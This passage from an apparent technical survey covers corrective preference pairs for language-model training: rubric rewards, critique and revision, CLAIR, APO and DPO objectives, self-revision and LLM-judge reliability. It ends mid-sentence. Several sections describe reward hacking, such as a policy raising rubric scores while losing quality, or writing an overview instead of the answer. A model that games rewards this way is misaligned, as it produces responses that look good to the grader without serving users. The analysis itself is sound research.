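A response that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1, and a very bad one can score below 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by the sum of all weights and words the faults positively, as in "avoids misinformation". The two formulas give the same score when every weight is positive.

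Suppose a reviser changes one sentence of the capsule reply to "Skip the missed capsule and take your next one at 10 as normal" and leaves the rest the same. A third reply reads: "Skip the missed capsule, because your next dose is less than two hours away, and take one capsule at 10 as normal. If you feel unwell, call your pharmacist. You can stop the course as soon as you feel better."

| Criterion | Weight | Draft | Correction | Third reply |
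|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to skip the missed capsule | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Tells the patient to take one capsule at 10 pm | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains that the next dose is too close | 2 | no | no | yes |
| Gives someone to contact if unwell | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Advises two capsules within two hours | −3 | yes | no | no |
| Score | | (3 + 1 − 3) / 10 = 0.1 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 | 10 / 10 = 1.0 |

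The rubric serves all four functions. A low score marks the draft as a failure, the unmet criteria show the reviser what to change, and the new score is used to check the correction and rank it above the draft. The information comes from whoever wrote the criteria. But as with PACE's known answer, a high score is weaker evidence of quality if the reviser has read the rubric before writing.

The third reply is poor because it contradicts the leaflet's instruction to finish the course, yet it gets a perfect score. A pipeline using this rubric would prefer it to the correction. A sixth criterion would fix this case, but the rubric's writer would have to foresee the error, and no list can cover every possible error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for including something,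 and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. After training on such rubrics, a policy can score higher while judges who don't use the rubric prefer the responses it gave before training.

Yes-or-no marking also doesn't distinguish a missing point from a wrong one. A reply that never mentions the missed capsule and a reply that tells the patient to take it both get "no" on the first criterion. The draft lost extra points only because the fifth criterion covered its mistake. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the judge mark each criterion as correct (1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), so the rubric's writer doesn't have to predict specific errors about the points in the rubric.

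### Whether rubric rewards train useful policies

Gunjal and colleagues built two datasets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the most successful variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10, with no formula involved.

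Compared with training on ratings made without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain may be more informative because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged responses both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation. A policy that had only learned to produce responses this judge scores highly would also have improved on HealthBench.

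Another experiment separated the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. It used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
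| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Compared with a rating alone, adding either a reference answer or a rubric raises the score by about 8 points, and adding both raises it by 12. So a model can write a useful rubric without a reference answer, although part of what the policy learns still seems to depend on a good answer being available. The weights on the rubric's criteria mattered less than the capsule example suggests. In another comparison, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about faults left it at 37.2%.

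Rubrics written by people did no better than the model's here, but experts may still be useful as editors. *ClinAlign* (Lyu et al., 2026) found that training with rubrics that doctors had revised produced better policies than training with the models' drafts.

Viswanathan and colleagues' work is closer to what a corrective pipeline needs, because it uses rubric scores to label preference pairs for DPO. For each of 130,000 instructions, several models of different sizes produced responses, and a larger model wrote a weighted checklist of the ways these could fail. A judge, helped by checking programs, scored two samples from the policy on every item. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item. Although this method selects between samples, a checklist built from real failures would also suit a reviser.

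Training with checklists raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, a benchmark of detailed instructions. When the same judge scored responses without a checklist, training lowered the result to 76.1. Training with one existing reward model raised it to 83.5 but lowered scores on IFEval, which tests instructions that can be checked exactly. Checklists were the only method that improved scores on all five benchmarks. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist that the response directly address the request.

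The largest gain comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on 5,166 prompts. Three models proposed criteria independently, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. On HealthBench-Hard, the benchmark's difficult subset, the policy improved as follows:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| Rubrics from a single model, yes-or-no marking | 23.6 to 26.0 |
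| Rubrics that three models agreed on, yes-or-no marking | 32.7 |
| The same rubrics, marked correct, missing or wrong | 36.4 |
| The same, with direct comparisons to break ties | 39.0 |

The judge used in training was different from the benchmark's judge, so these gains are less likely to reflect only one model's preferences. But it isn't clear that the policy learned much medicine. Its final score was slightly above GPT-5 Mini's and more than double Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and both of those models had helped write the criteria. On MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge, it improved only from 16.6 to 17.0, while those two models scored above 45. Training probably taught it what a thorough medical answer should include. It also became worse at following exact instructions, with its IFEval score falling from 87.3 to 74.7.

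A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better policy, either. Zhang and colleagues compared marking each criterion yes or no with rating it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings tested, yet training on them produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with identical scores.

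Rubrics can also supplement a known answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would not detect. Such rubrics could help with the lucky guesses that PACE tries to avoid.

### Overall preferences and disagreement among people

The simplest substitute is a judge's overall preference between the draft and the correction. This adds whatever the judge model learned in training that the policy didn't, which is little if they are the same model. Unlike a rubric, an overall preference isn't limited to a list of criteria. A judge given the leaflet could reject the third capsule reply for its advice to stop early, which no criterion covered. But a preference alone doesn't show the reviser what to fix, and the judge may have preferred the reply for its length or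 tone.

Even an excellent judge can't settle questions on which people differ. Suppose 60% of patients prefer the corrected reply with its opening reassurance and 40% prefer it without. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If many different patients label such pairs, the average DPO loss is lowest when the policy's own reward difference is also 0.41. A judge that always sides with the majority labels every pair the same way, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Training then turns a mild preference into a near-certainty, even though each label matches what most patients want.

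Breaking a response into criteria reduces this disagreement but doesn't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three frontier models with human graders on whether medical and science responses met individual criteria. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which is within the range earlier studies found among human graders. People also have to agree on the weights. A capsule reply that explains why to skip the dose but doesn't mention the pharmacist scores 0.9, against 0.8 for the correction. Giving the explanation a weight of 1 and the pharmacist a weight of 2 would swap the two scores and reverse the preference label.

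## Finding the fault and writing the correction

Correcting a draft takes two skills, finding the fault and writing something better, and a model may have either without the other. In the capsule reply, the fault is the advice to take the missed capsule an hour before the next dose. A good correction replaces that advice and keeps the reassurance, the 10 pm dose and the mention of the pharmacist. A model could notice that the timing is wrong but then change the 10 pm dose, which was right. It could also write a good reply from scratch without identifying the error, as PACE's reviser sometimes does.

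Developers also have to choose which model writes the correction. The policy costs little to run and its corrections resemble its other responses, but it made the original mistake. A stronger model probably encodes more knowledge, but it writes text that the policy would be unlikely to produce, which affects which training methods work.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a model correct its own responses at scale. They wanted to make a helpful model harmless without collecting human labels for harm. They gave the model prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers told the model to identify what was harmful about its response, and it wrote that hacking is an invasion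 of privacy and possibly illegal. They then told it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking. They repeated this cycle several times for each response, each time drawing a principle at random from a short list called the "constitution".

Finding the fault was fairly easy here because the prompts invited one kind of fault and the instructions named it. Even so, revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first.

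Bai and colleagues used supervised training to teach a model to imitate the final revisions. They left out the harmful drafts and never used the revisions in preference pairs. Their preference data came from the next stage, in which the newly trained model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt and an AI judge picked the better one according to a principle from the constitution. The researchers combined these selected pairs with human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model, which they then used for reinforcement learning.

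Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmlessness. This is good evidence for AI feedback but not for corrective pairs, because no draft was paired with its own revision.

### Minimal revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues paired drafts with their revisions in a method they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer", reasoning about what to improve and copying everything else. In one example from the paper, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and mostly follows the draft's outline. The prompt does not give GPT-4 Turbo the option of leaving a good draft unchanged.

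The researchers built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts for comparison:

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared tokens | Character edits between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the draft | Policy's draft | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Policy's sample that GPT-4 Turbo preferred | Policy's other sample | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better response from other models | Worse response from other models | 18.05% | 1,203 |
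| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own response, written without the draft | Policy's draft | 24.35% | 1,607 |

The Stronger Preferred dataset is a useful control for CLAIR. In both, GPT-4 Turbo writes every chosen response and the policy writes every rejected one, so any difference in results should come from whether GPT-4 Turbo worked from the policy's draft.

The team discarded CLAIR revisions that changed a draft's length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4 Turbo misunderstood the prompt. The length filter and formatting failures together removed about 3,000 pairs.

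They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with several training objectives. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, which has a June 2024 and an August 2024 version. The untrained model scored 41.45% on the June version. Training made 18 passes over the data, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the model after each one. The best gains on the June version, in percentage points, were as follows:

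| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 | +4.00 | +1.10 | −5.00 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +4.65 | +0.80 | −1.70 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | +3.65 | +2.70 | −6.50 |

Whether corrective pairs work better than selected pairs from the same policy depends heavily on the training objective. With DPO, corrective pairs barely help and selected pairs do much better, whereas with APO-zero, corrective pairs do much better and close 45% of the gap between the policy and GPT-4 Turbo.

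### Why the training objective matters so much

APO stands for anchored preference optimization. Unlike DPO, it controls which way each probability moves. Write r⁺ for β log(π/π_ref) of the chosen response and r⁻ for the same quantity for the rejected one. Both start at zero and rise or fall with the response's probability. The two losses are

APO-zero loss = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

APO-down loss = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

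APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. In the earlier email example, the corrected email became more likely in outcome A, as with APO-zero, and less likely in outcome B, as with APO-down.

| | r⁺ | r⁻ | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
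| Outcome A | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.40 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Outcome B | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0.40 | −0.16 | −0.24 |

Unlike DPO, APO-zero slightly favours A, and APO-down strongly favours B.

GPT-4 Turbo's revisions are usually better than what the policy writes, so training should make them more likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked 100 held-out pairs from each dataset and found that DPO behaved like APO-zero in its first steps, then like APO-down. On CLAIR data, DPO therefore made good corrections less likely for most of training. Whether training raises or lowers the likelihood of the chosen responses matters less for selected pairs, where those responses are only slightly better than the policy's average. All three objectives gave similar results on these pairs. APO-down suits a policy that is already better than the chosen responses, and it did best on the off-policy data, where weaker models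 had written about 80% of them.

If this explanation is right, the reviser and the objective should be chosen together. DPO may be adequate when the policy revises its own work, as in PACE, because the corrections are already fairly likely under the policy. A stronger reviser probably calls for APO-zero or a similar objective.

The comparison with Stronger Preferred is the best evidence that revising a draft adds something beyond access to a stronger model. Under APO-zero, the two datasets differ by more than nine points. But there are several reasons for caution about CLAIR's headline result:

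- The +7.65 is the best of 18 scores on the test itself. The average over all 18 was +2.93, compared with +1.60 for on-policy selected pairs with their best objective.
- On the August version, CLAIR's lead under APO-zero shrank to 5.95 against 5.35. With DPO, it was nearly level with selected pairs, at 5.05 against 5.20.
- About four of the 7.65 points came from trivia questions, on which accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

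The team also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an LLM judge compares responses to general instructions, with an adjustment for length. CLAIR's best result was +5.08, compared with +7.63 for on-policy selected pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues put more weight on MixEval-Hard because it has known answers and costs less to run. That is reasonable, but corrective pairs, though ahead on factual questions, did worse on the test that most resembles open-ended writing.

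### Revision without outside help

A pipeline wouldn't need a stronger reviser if the policy could find and fix its own faults. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested this by having five language models and a group of crowdworkers revise answers under the same conditions. Each participant answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. In one task, participants read a film review and estimated its rating from 1 to 10. In another, they chose which of four explanations matched an answer to a mathematics problem.

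| | Rating error before | Rating error after | Improvement | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 | 1.86 | −5.1% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 | 1.94 | −8.4% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 | 2.24 | −11.5% | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 2.02 | −14.8% | 80.1% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 | 2.06 | −29.2% | 82.9% | 81.5% |
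| People (average) | 2.43 | 2.00 | +17.8% | 83.0% | 88.0% |

Rating error is the mean squared difference from the true rating, so lower is better. Every model got worse at rating when it revised, but the multiple-choice results hardly changed. People improved on both tasks, but they had more room to improve on the ratings. Four of the five models did better on their first attempt than the average person did after revising.

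Tao and colleagues explain the models' failure in terms of information. A model produces its first answer from the question alone, so anyone who already has the question and the model learns nothing new about the truth from seeing that answer. Formally, the mutual information I(y*; ŷ | x) is zero, where x is the question, y* is the true answer and ŷ is the model's first answer. On this account, revision can only help reliably if new information comes from outside, for example from a test result, a person's comment or a better-informed model.

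This argument seems too strong as an explanation of the results. It applies to an ideal reasoner, but a real model doesn't extract everything from a question on its first attempt, so checking its work could still help. The crowdworkers also saw only the question and an earlier answer, and they improved. A lack of new information explains why revision might not help, but it doesn't explain why revision made the results worse.

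Tao and colleagues suggest that the models drifted towards their typical answers, losing details that the first attempt had captured. The prompt also contributed, because it presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers instead told models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less harm, though their ratings still got worse.

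They also tried to separate finding errors from fixing them. On the multiple-choice task, models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some sense of where they had erred. On the ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6. In another experiment, the researchers told each model whether its multiple-choice answer was right, but not which answer was correct. A model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%. The other two models corrected only 17%, often keeping an answer they had just been told was wrong.

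Stronger models tended to improve weaker models' answers, which supports using a stronger reviser. More rounds of revision did not help. In experiments with up to five rounds, any gains on the multiple-choice task almost disappeared after the first. The main models date from 2024 and early 2025, but GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on that task, falling from 84.2% to 83.1%.

### From ratings to writing

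We can learn only a limited amount about revising prose from a rating task. A rating is a single number with one correct value, so changing it replaces the whole answer. A reviser can check one sentence of the capsule reply against the leaflet, fix it, and keep the rest. Prose may therefore be easier to improve than a rating.

*RefineBench* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it includes open-ended tasks and scores responses with checklists. Models still improved little without guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and gained only 1.8 points over repeated attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Large models came close to a perfect score within five rounds when they were told in words what to fix. This fits the view that revision needs outside information, but if the feedback named the points that the checklist scored, the result mainly shows that models can follow instructions.

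Specific feedback is less effective on longer work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models wrote whole projects, including code and a paper, then revised them twice using rubric scores and comments. When a model changed a file connected to a criterion with less than full marks, the score on that criterion rose in 47% of cases, fell in 6%, and stayed the same in the rest. The median paper grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300.

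That growth seems typical of how models revise. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) compared suggestions by three models with those of expert human editors. The models mostly proposed additions, while the editors were more willing to remove, replace or rewrite text. For a guide to planning food for a backpacking trip, GPT-4o suggested recommending vitamins and supplements, and an editor suggested condensing two paragraphs.

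Gooding and colleagues then had each model revise documents in ten rounds, with five of its own suggested edits per round, and asked people to compare the results with the originals. GPT-4o changed little and improved its documents steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out its edits most accurately but received the lowest ratings, apparently because it added so much text that the documents drifted from their original purpose. Across all three models, larger insertions were associated with lower ratings and larger deletions with higher ones. The researchers deliberately selected varied edits, which may have increased the drift. The finding is still important for corrective pairs because it shows that a model can carry out its suggested edits accurately and produce a version that people like less.

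The models were also poor at recognizing which of their own suggestions people would accept, even when given examples. The number of suggestions accepted varied far more between raters than between documents, so part of the models' apparent error may come from the raters' lack of a shared standard.

Revision doesn't always drift. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, telling it to preserve all claims and numbers. At the least random setting, the first revision changed about 6% of the characters, and the text stopped changing after 2.6 rounds on average. The short texts and strict instructions probably explain much of the difference from Gooding and colleagues' results.

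It is harder to tell whether these abstracts improved. An LLM judge preferred the final version of all ten abstracts it assessed, and its average conciseness score rose from 4.2 after one revision to 5.0 after ten. The later revisions were mostly tiny, so such a large increase is a little suspicious. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) also reports rising scores over successive drafts of stories, with smaller gains in later rounds. In that study, the model that scored each story had also written the feedback on it, so scores may have risen partly because the model was approving changes it had requested.

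For a corrective pipeline, one revision with specific feedback seems a better choice than a long chain of revisions. A judge could supply that feedback, provided it identifies real faults.

### Finding faults in sound work

A model that looks for faults will often find one whether or not it exists. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide whether each program met its written requirements without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, the models rejected these shares of the correct programs:

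| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when they also had to supply a fix than when they only gave a verdict. The prompt put the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so the models became stricter before they had written either. They also caught slightly more real faults when they were stricter. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of faulty programs with the simplest prompt and none with the other two.

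In a corrective pipeline, a model has to find a fault, explain it and fix it. If 500 of 1,000 programs were faulty, GPT-4o would reject all 500 and also 366 of the sound ones, at the rates it showed with the longest prompt. 42% of its corrections would then be to programs that had no fault.

In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it relied on requirements that the task did not contain. When models were right to reject a program, they almost always described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but they identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In one case, a program for counting digits stopped at the wrong value, and the model described this as missing logic. A reviser that relies on such a diagnosis may change the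 wrong part of the program.

Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running the original program and the proposed fix on the same tests. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overruled the rejection. Across the five models, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, with only a small increase in faulty programs accepted.

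Prose has no equivalent test, and no clear line separates sound drafts from faulty ones. An unnecessary revision may do no harm if it improves the draft. But if the reviser only changes the wording, the pair trains the policy to prefer the reviser's style. Letting the reviser answer that no change is needed would be an easy precaution, and a later check could reject revisions that don't improve the draft.

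### Making a good response worse

Another way to avoid relying on unreliable revisers is to make a good response worse on purpose, as RISE does in mathematics. In the capsule example, changing "skip" to "take" reliably makes the reply worse and requires no medical knowledge.

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, built preference pairs by having Claude Sonnet 4 improve weak tutor replies to students' mistakes and worsen good ones. The model usually changed one quality at a time, such as clarity or whether the reply addressed the student's central misunderstanding. For example, when a student answers 99 to 6 × 9 + 2, a good reply might remind them to multiply before adding, while "Very good try" doesn't address the mistake.

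Two people checked samples of the resulting pairs and agreed with the intended order in 97% and 92% of cases. When Petukhova and Kochmar asked language models to judge existing pairs of tutor replies, the models matched human preferences only 58% to 66% of the time. The comparison favours the constructed pairs because many of the existing pairs contained replies of similar quality, but a label is still much easier to get right when the pipeline has created the difference itself.

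The researchers used the pairs to train small reward models rather than a tutor. A model with half a billion parameters agreed with human preferences on 68% of 414 test pairs when trained only on rankings derived from existing annotations. Adding one group of constructed pairs at a time gave these results:

| Quality changed | Weak replies improved | Good replies worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the central misunderstanding | 74% | 71% |
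| Guides the student step by step | 69% | 71% |
| Is clear and coherent | 69% | 73% |

Neither direction is consistently better, and with so few test pairs, differences of two to four points could easily be due to chance. The improved replies about central misunderstandings were one of the two most successful groups here, but adding them made no real difference to two larger models.

Degraded pairs look less suitable for training a policy. As with RISE, the policy may rarely make the inserted fault by itself, and the chosen response is only as good as the original. Artificial faults are more useful for training a reward model or judge, which needs to recognize mistakes from many sources, including some the current policy doesn't make.

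## How reliably an LLM judge picks the better response

After a reviser rewrites a draft, an LLM judge decides whether the new version is better. In the capsule example, it should prefer the reply that tells the patient to skip the missed dose. If the judge often prefers the wrong version, the pipeline trains the policy towards the worse responses. There are several ways to measure a judge's reliability, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

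### Agreement, accuracy and repeatability

The most common measure is how often a judge agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. People still cite this figure, although it is easy to misread and GPT-4 is now an old model.

An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 80% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time. A judge that only reaches 68% is about as good as one person and worse than a panel's majority vote.

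A judge can also agree with people for poor reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that predictors using only the surface form of responses, not their meaning, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. This makes an 80% agreement rate less impressive than a comparison with the 50% expected from random guessing would suggest.

Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

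κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the two labellers actually agree, and p_e is how often luck alone would make them agree. If a judge and a person each accept 90% of corrections, they agree 82% of the time even when they decide independently. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17. In a choice between two responses in random order, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.70.

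Kappa doesn't distinguish between types of error. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts almost equally, with kappas of 0.726 and 0.715. But GPT-5.4 made about 1.3 false negatives for each false positive, whereas the stricter Gemini and Claude judges made more than three. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 as its judge because the model's errors are more balanced. A stricter judge might be a reasonable choice for a corrective pipeline, since a false negative only discards a good correction, while a false positive puts a bad pair into training.

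Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy directly if they know which response is better. This usually requires questions with correct answers, so high accuracy may not carry over to judgments of tone or helpfulness.

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict twice, either on identical input or after the two responses swap places. A judge must be repeatable to be reliable, but repeatability is far from enough. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-70B chose the same response in both orders on 72% of the pairs in one benchmark, but this included 19% where it chose the wrong response both times, leaving only 53% where it was right both times.

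### Scores on judge benchmarks

Two of the main benchmarks are JudgeBench, which pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, and RewardBench 2, in which the judge has to find the best of four responses. A third, RM-Bench, tests whether the judge can detect subtle differences in content. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, 2026) reports that scores on its benchmark correlate well with how useful a reward model is in practice, both for choosing among samples and for reinforcement learning.

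In October 2026, Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, published results for four judges on all three:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 (chance 25%) | RM-Bench (chance 50%) | JudgeBench (chance 50%) | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 67.6% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2% | 72.6% | 61.5% | not tested |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87.6% | 92.3% | 76.4% | 0.2% |
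| CLM-v0.1-8B | 35.1% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 0.02% |

The two Qwen3 models are ordinary LLM judges. Skywork is a reward model that scores each response separately, so the order of the responses hardly matters. CLM compares responses by the similarity of their vector representations. Its judgments are almost perfectly repeatable but close to useless, so repeatability alone is little evidence that a judge picks the better response.

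The larger Qwen3 model scores higher on two benchmarks but not on JudgeBench, where a judge often needs the correct answer to tell which response is wrong. Skywork does much better, although its RewardBench 2 score slightly overstates its accuracy, because Nandakishore chose it for having the top score on that benchmark among open models of its size.

Stronger judges than these are available. The Qwen3 models also had to answer within 64 tokens, which left no room to reason first. Comparable scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. The nearest substitute is *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers tasks that combine text and images. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% to 75% on it, while people scored above 90% on pairs chosen because experts agreed about them.

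Newer models appear to judge correctness very accurately when they are given the right answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 600 difficult questions. For each question, the judges saw the verified answer and decided whether another model's response was correct. Their verdicts were 96.5% accurate on average. That figure is probably too high, because the study took the judges' own verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed. This settled 553 of the 600 labels, and an error that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

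Judges with similar accuracy also made very different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were false positives. Changing the model shifted leniency by up to 56 percentage points, and more detailed prompts reduced it by up to 29 points without much effect on accuracy. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore switch judges and accept many more bad corrections.

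### Why corrective pairs may be harder

Two responses can be close in wording but not in quality, which matters for corrections. The draft capsule reply and its correction share most of their words, but only the draft gives dangerous advice. Two replies could also be equally good in completely different words.

Judges are clearly less accurate when the responses are close in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's accuracy at comparing responses rose from 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% for the largest. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) found a similar trend for a much newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked scientific candidates by a measured property. Its accuracy was near chance on close pairs and only about 65% on the pairs that were furthest apart.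 That task depends more on scientific prediction than on reading, so its absolute scores are weak evidence of how well LLMs judge prose.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that errors on close pairs are often harmless. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two verdicts differ by the gap in reward, so when the gap is small, both verdicts are almost equally likely and a "wrong" one is weak evidence against a judge. They had six small models rank school texts by how easy they were to understand and student essays by quality, then compared the rankings with human ones. When the order of the two school texts in a pair was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant. How well a judge's ranking matched the human one was strongly predicted by its consistency on distant pairs but barely by its consistency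 on close ones.

This is reassuring for anyone building a ranking, because errors on near-ties average out over many comparisons. But a corrective pipeline may compare each draft with its correction only once. If the two are equally good, a wrong label does little direct harm, though it may teach the policy an arbitrary habit. If one says "take" and the other says "skip", a wrong label does a lot of harm, even though the two replies look almost the same.

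The best evidence on changes like that one comes from Chen and colleagues, who made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven LLM judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the meaning, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into "improves performance in all basins", and human annotators confirmed which way each of these should move the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They were better at detecting increases in a claim's scope than increases in its certainty.

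That 31.9% may understate how well judges do on corrective pairs. The judges assessed each claim by itself, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that stylistic edits rarely changed the verdict. A judge that sees both versions together can directly compare the words that differ. There seems to be no published study of how accurately judges compare a draft with its correction, or of how accuracy varies with how similar the two are.

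An LLM judge can be unreliable when forced to choose between two responses it scores almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini often reversed their choice on such pairs when asked again. A judge's stated confidence may not show which choices are unreliable. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), where language models compared search results, one model's average confidence was 0.979 for correct verdicts and 0.964 for incorrect ones.

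### PACE's audit of accepted solutions

Rao and colleagues' work on PACE includes a rare direct comparison between LLM judges and experts on responses that had already passed a check. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and a verifier accepted or rejected each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, then sampled accepted solutions from each group.

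Three people with doctorates in mathematics marked 100 solutions per group without knowing which group each came from. Two LLM judges marked 1,000 per group. The judges' instructions were strict: they had to fail any solution with unsupported reasoning, even if its answer was right, and any solution they were not convinced by. Rao and colleagues report these shares of wrongly accepted solutions:

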